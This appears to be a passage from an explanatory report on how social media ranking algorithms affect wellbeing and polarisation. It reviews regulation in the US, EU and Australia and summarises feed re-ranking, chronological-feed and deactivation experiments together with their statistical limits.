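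These terms mainly target health, by protecting sleep and limiting time on the app, and self-respect, by reducing comparisons with others. The office lists no requirement to measure teenagers' wellbeing or meet a target for it. Apart from the optional feed, the terms contain little about the ranking objective, so Meta could still rank by predicted engagement within the two hours. The time limits should have more effect than the optional feed because they apply by default. Instagram's own test suggests hiding likes will slightly reduce social comparison. Because the settlement ended the trial, no jury decided whether Meta's designs had harmed anyone.

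The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, imposes a more general duty. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, for instance by adapting their recommenders, and Article 38 requires them to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of wellbeing, so platforms can largely choose their own evidence. In an early enforcement case, the European Commission objected that a TikTok Lite programme, which rewarded people for activities such as watching videos, might be addictive. In August 2024 it made TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU binding. The case did not address the objective TikTok uses to rank videos.

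Australia is considering a stronger right to switch ranking off. *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) says the proposed law would make platforms offer a feed containing only accounts the user follows, and make such feeds the default. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) describes a requirement to prompt users to turn ranking off, which would probably affect fewer people than a new default would. The communications minister, Annika Wells, argues that platforms have optimised for engagement and attachment, "not for well-being". Her proposal would give people a choice, but doesn't specify a dimension of wellbeing to improve or measure.

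Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. He blamed companies, brands and publishers, whose posts end up filling the feed. Constantin replies that the bill's supporters want lower engagement. That doesn't address the fall in satisfaction, which could be a real loss for users. But Mosseri's reported figure is only for engagement. A sharp fall in satisfaction would be somewhat surprising, since companies have found it hard to change satisfaction through ranking, though few of their tests were as drastic as removing ranking altogether. Instagram could publish its results so that outsiders can judge.

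Older evidence from Twitter gives the worry some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that users Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 per cent higher. Twitter's usual ranking took account of quality as well as engagement, so people without it lost some protection from bad posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones false. A platform could instead reduce the weight on predicted engagement and keep the quality ratings.

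## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

Outside researchers can test changes to a feed without waiting for the platform to publish its own tests. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts the platform's posts and reorders them before they appear on the screen. The platform has already chosen most of these posts, so the researchers are testing a second ranking on top of the first. But they can assign the altered feed at random. People in a bad mood may be more likely to open Twitter, but they are no more likely than other volunteers to get the altered feed. If the groups later differ, that is good evidence that the feed caused the difference.

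### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* was larger and longer than earlier experiments with browser extensions. It covered 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the presidential election. Teams of researchers competed to design rankers that might improve relations between people. The organisers tested three of the entries and two rankers of their own choosing. About 1,400 people got each ranker, and about 2,700 kept the platforms' usual feeds.

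| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat |
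| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15 per cent of the feed |

The first two rankers only reorder what is already there. The second uses a weighted sum:

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Each term averages the ratings of several classifiers. Suppose a furious but well-argued post scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, and a personal story scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Uprank Bridging ranks the furious post first, by 0.7 to 0.6, but adding the penalties for divisive rhetoric and toxicity puts the story first, by 0.55 to 0.20.

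The control group's posts also passed through the researchers' server, and every group had the same built-in delay, so a slower feed could not explain the results. Participants answered surveys when they joined, in the week before the election, and in the days before the January inauguration. By the last survey, they had used the altered feeds for three or four months.

### Less polarisation, worse experiences

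The main target was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with results significant at the 5 per cent level in bold. A negative number is an improvement for polarisation and a deterioration for the other two measures.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Neely index | WHO-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
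| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 |

Participants rated their own party about 40 points warmer than the other on a 100-point scale, and the rankers narrowed this gap by about 1.5 points. The gap has grown by around 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the researchers compare the effect to undoing two and a half years of growth. Participants also became slightly more inclined to think most people can be trusted. The rankers had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, built partly to teach people about current events,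 didn't improve their scores on a quiz about recent headlines.

The Neely index of good and bad experiences fell, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. The evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarisation. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance, and with ten independent tests there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will look significant by luck. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and of these two results only the Neely one meets that threshold. However, all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

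A single post can have both effects. Suppose a Democrat's feed shows a Republican senator arguing for more solar power instead of a friend's joke about the election. The Democrat may think a little better of Republicans, but may also enjoy the evening less and have one less reason to write to the friend. The researchers similarly suggest that news is often upsetting, that reading things that contradict one's assumptions can be unpleasant, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may have displaced ones people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own account of the results, adds that nobody had properly tested the rankers on users first. Unfamiliar accounts are probably not the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also inserted posts from them and hardly changed the index.

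It would help to know which of the index's four questions people answered differently. The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed two separate outcomes, one combining meaningful connection with negative personal experiences and the other combining useful learning with posts that were bad for the world. The researchers later merged all four questions into one index because, they said, the survey's designers meant them to be used together. Add News may have taught people something useful while also showing them more posts they considered bad for the world. If so, the merged index would hide the gain, which is the usual drawback of averaging over dimensions.

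Averaging over people also hides a difference by party. The index fell by about 0.050 standard deviations among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, but by only 0.015 among everyone else.

To choose between these rankers, a designer would need to weigh polarisation against experience. The improvement from Add News outweighs the harm only if a standard deviation of polarisation matters more than about 1.5 times as much as a standard deviation of experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like a better choice on almost any weights, since it reduced polarisation by nearly as much with little sign of worse experiences. But the differences between the rankers are uncertain. And on most theories of wellbeing, disliking the other party isn't in itself bad for the user, so the choice is partly between the user's own good and society's.

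### Time on the three platforms

In the researchers' headline figures, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Each change is less than half a minute a day, but that is roughly 7 per cent of desktop time on Facebook and 11 per cent on each of the others. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't always the best one, even for the platform's own purposes.

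The figure for X may not cover all five rankers, because the headline numbers are almost identical to those in the paper's supplement for the two bridging rankers alone. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by 0.51 minutes a day, and a simple average of the five rankers' separate results gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes. More time on X also doesn't show that its users were better off.

### What the wellbeing result rules out

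The pooled effect on the WHO-5 was −0.003 standard deviations (standard error 0.019, 95 per cent confidence interval about −0.040 to 0.034). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval runs from 0.8 points worse to 0.7 points better on the 100-point scale, far short of a clinically relevant change. This conversion is rough because the trial offered five possible answers to each statement instead of the usual six. The altered feeds clearly didn't transform the average participant's mood, but the interval only just excludes a benefit as small as the one in the earlier example, in which one user in five began to wake up a little more rested.

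That interval applies only to changing feeds in a desktop browser, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. To join, people had to report doing at least 30 per cent of their social media use on a computer. If the true share was a third and the effect is proportional to the time spent with the altered feed, changing the feed everywhere would have three times the effect. The interval would then widen to between −0.12 and 0.10, which includes effects large enough to matter.

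The real share may have been smaller. About half the participants estimated that they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about ten minutes of active use a day across the three sites, though that average probably includes days when people didn't visit them. The three rankers that inserted posts also started late on Facebook, on 21 October, so some people answered the second survey after little more than a week of the full treatment.

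Dropout also weakens the result. The researchers had planned for as many as 12,000 final surveys and received 3,739. About 53 per cent of participants answered at least one survey after joining, and the rate was nearly the same with and without an altered feed. This makes serious bias less likely, but equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people left. If the new feed made 50 out of 1,000 people so miserable that they quit the study, and 50 out of 1,000 people in the control group quit because they were busy, the dropout rates would match but the survey would miss the people the feed harmed most. The researchers checked that people's characteristics at the start didn't predict dropout differently in the two groups, but they couldn't ask those who left how they felt afterwards.

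### Hostile posts and momentary anger

The WHO-5 has only positive statements, so a feed that made people less angry but no calmer or more cheerful might not change their scores. An experiment on X found this pattern of emotions.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) asked people, as they scrolled, how they felt. *Science* published a later version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 participants were American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the researchers left their feeds unchanged for the first three.

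A language model then checked each political post for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. Before the feeds changed, about one in ten posts that participants saw was hostile.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91 per cent fewer of them. In the other, they inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day. In short surveys inside the feed, participants rated one positive and one negative emotion from 0 to 100. The table gives the differences from the control groups, with 95 per cent intervals.

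| Emotion | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |
| Excitement | No significant change | No significant change |
| Calm | No significant change | No significant change |

The experience-sampling study of Twitter described earlier found more outrage when people had just used the site, but could not establish whether the site had caused it. These results fill that gap because exposure to the hostile posts was random, and anger and sadness rose and fell with it.

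The 5-point difference in the first experiment is probably larger than the average effect over a whole session, because the survey appeared directly after the place where a hostile post had been. People in the control group had often just read that post when they answered, while people in the treatment group had not, so the contrast between the groups should have been greatest at that moment.

The day after the study, the researchers asked people how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media that week, and found no significant differences. They suggest that the effects were short-lived. People may also be unable to recall a week of small irritations well enough to report them on a five-point scale. On a hedonist's view, someone who is briefly angry ten times a day has a worse week even if they don't remember it.

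The effect on feelings about the other party was more lasting. After the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time on X, visits, likes or reposts. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of the site, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

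This intervention was narrower than the five rankers in the Challenge. It removed something unpleasant without putting anything unfamiliar in its place, which may be why it improved both mood and attitudes. However, Piccardi and colleagues didn't use the Neely questions, so nobody knows whether their participants also lost something they valued.

### A feed built from what users said they wanted

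Piccardi and colleagues decided for their participants which posts to move down. Milli and colleagues instead tested what would happen if people's own answers determined the order. Their study is an audit of what Twitter's ranking selected, and nobody used the alternative feed.

In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the top ten from Twitter's engagement-based ranking, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

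The tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking made people angrier than the most recent tweets did, by 0.27 standard deviations. They also made people happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, and people wanted to see them slightly more, by 0.06. But for political tweets, people wanted to see Twitter's selections less than the most recent ones, by 0.18.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. Compared with the engagement feed, it made readers happier, less angry, less sad and less anxious. It also contained less partisan and less hostile material.

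The new feed did worse in its treatment of political opponents. Most of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by people on the other side. Most of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. People's views of either side were not significantly different after reading this feed than after reading the engagement feed. A list theorist who values understanding might therefore count the new feed as a loss on that dimension, even though its readers felt better. A preference theorist would have less reason to object, since people got the tweets they asked for.

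The problem may be fairly easy to reduce. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. If someone says yes to 14 of the 20, the original method picks ten of the 14 at random. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets that expressed less hostility towards the other side. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without adding more from the reader's own side. The designers' values affected the order only where people's stated preferences didn't settle it.

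These results come from a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter had already chosen for engagement. People may be willing to read polite tweets from opponents, but the twenty tweets in the pool may not have included many. The audit also couldn't measure how a feed used for months would change what authors wrote and whom readers followed.

### Switching the ranking off

Some experiments remove the platform's ranking instead of altering it. In 2020, academics working with Meta tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The feeds reduced the time people spent on the apps, but the academics detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

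Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, explain why such a null result can mislead. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed before, so they could test switching the algorithm on as well as switching it off. A total of 4,965 people completed the study.

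Switching the algorithmic feed on increased people's engagement and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off had no significant effect on either. A likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and people who switch it off keep the accounts they already follow. Switching it off therefore doesn't return someone to the feed they would have had without it. However, the two groups had chosen different settings before the study, and they might also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

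The experiment included a question about life satisfaction. Switching the algorithm on lowered satisfaction by 0.033 standard deviations and switching it off lowered satisfaction by 0.010, but neither effect was statistically significant. The reported p-values imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 0.10 worse to 0.04 better for switching on, and 0.05 worse to 0.03 better for switching off. The second interval is fairly strong evidence that a few weeks on a chronological feed won't make X's existing users much more satisfied with their lives.

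An experiment with a chronological feed is weaker evidence about ranking in general, because the feed changes many things at once and these may affect wellbeing in different ways. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, posts from news organisations made up 27 per cent of the chronological feed and 11 per cent of the algorithmic one, while posts from entertainment accounts made up 42 and 52 per cent. If extra news makes people's experiences worse, as the Add News results suggest, it could cancel out a benefit from seeing fewer provocative posts. An experiment that changes one kind of post at a time can separate these effects.

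### Leaving the platform

The best-known experiments on wellbeing and social media paid people to stop using it rather than changing their feeds. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported the first large one in 2020, in "The Welfare Effects of Social Media". People who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections freed up about an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone and some with friends and family. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept their accounts. They also became less polarised and knew less about the news.

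Later studies found broadly similar effects on wellbeing. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Nejla Asimovic and colleagues found suggestive evidence that wellbeing improved after one week without Facebook, though people who left knew less about current events. They also thought worse of other ethnic groups, and this effect seemed stronger in places with little ethnic mixing. Before the 2020 American election, a much larger experiment compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Exploratory analysis suggested that the gains from leaving Facebook went mainly to people over 35, and those from leaving Instagram to women under 25.

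Better ranking could achieve more than these figures, because they measure the effect of leaving an app, which depends on what people do instead. A re-ranking experiment instead compares two versions of the app. Suppose an evening on an app is worth 3 to both Ana and Ben, and a better ranking would make it worth 4. Without the app, Ana would see friends, which is worth 5 to her, and Ben would sit alone, which is worth 1 to him. Leaving would make Ana better off by 2 and Ben worse off by 2, so an experiment that averaged over them would find no effect. The better ranking would make each of them better off by 1.

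People who leave also lose things that have little to do with the ranking, such as event invitations and messages from relatives, and escape things the ranking doesn't control, such as notifications. These experiments also can't show what would happen if a whole group of friends left together. Similarly, re-ranking experiments can't show what would happen if everyone had the new feed and authors began to write for it.

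The deactivation results suggest that a useful improvement in ranking could easily have had too small an effect on WHO-5 scores for the Challenge to detect. If improving every feed a person sees brought half the benefit of leaving Facebook in 2020, the gain would be 0.03 standard deviations. If the extension reached a third of people's use, the expected effect would be 0.01. The trial would have needed nearly 30 times as many people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that.

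### Dimensions the experiments tested

The experiments that altered or replaced feeds have measured only a few of the things that might make a life go well: recent mood, momentary anger and sadness, overall life satisfaction, knowledge of the news and attitudes towards political opponents. The Challenge also asked about meaningful connection and useful learning, but has reported them only as part of the combined index. None of the re-ranking experiments measured whether people grew closer to their friends, achieved more, had a stronger sense of purpose or felt more in control of their time. Sleep appears only in the WHO-5 statement about waking up rested.

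The researchers' targets were narrower still. They ranked posts by hostility, constructive language, appeal to both parties or reliable sourcing, and measured wellbeing afterwards. None ranked posts by their predicted effect on several dimensions of a reader's wellbeing. Stanford University (2025) reports that Piccardi's team is now looking into similar interventions that aim to improve mental health, which would make one part of wellbeing the target of the ranking. To test a score with several parts, researchers would also have to compare it with a ranking for mood alone to tell whether the other dimensions had added anything.
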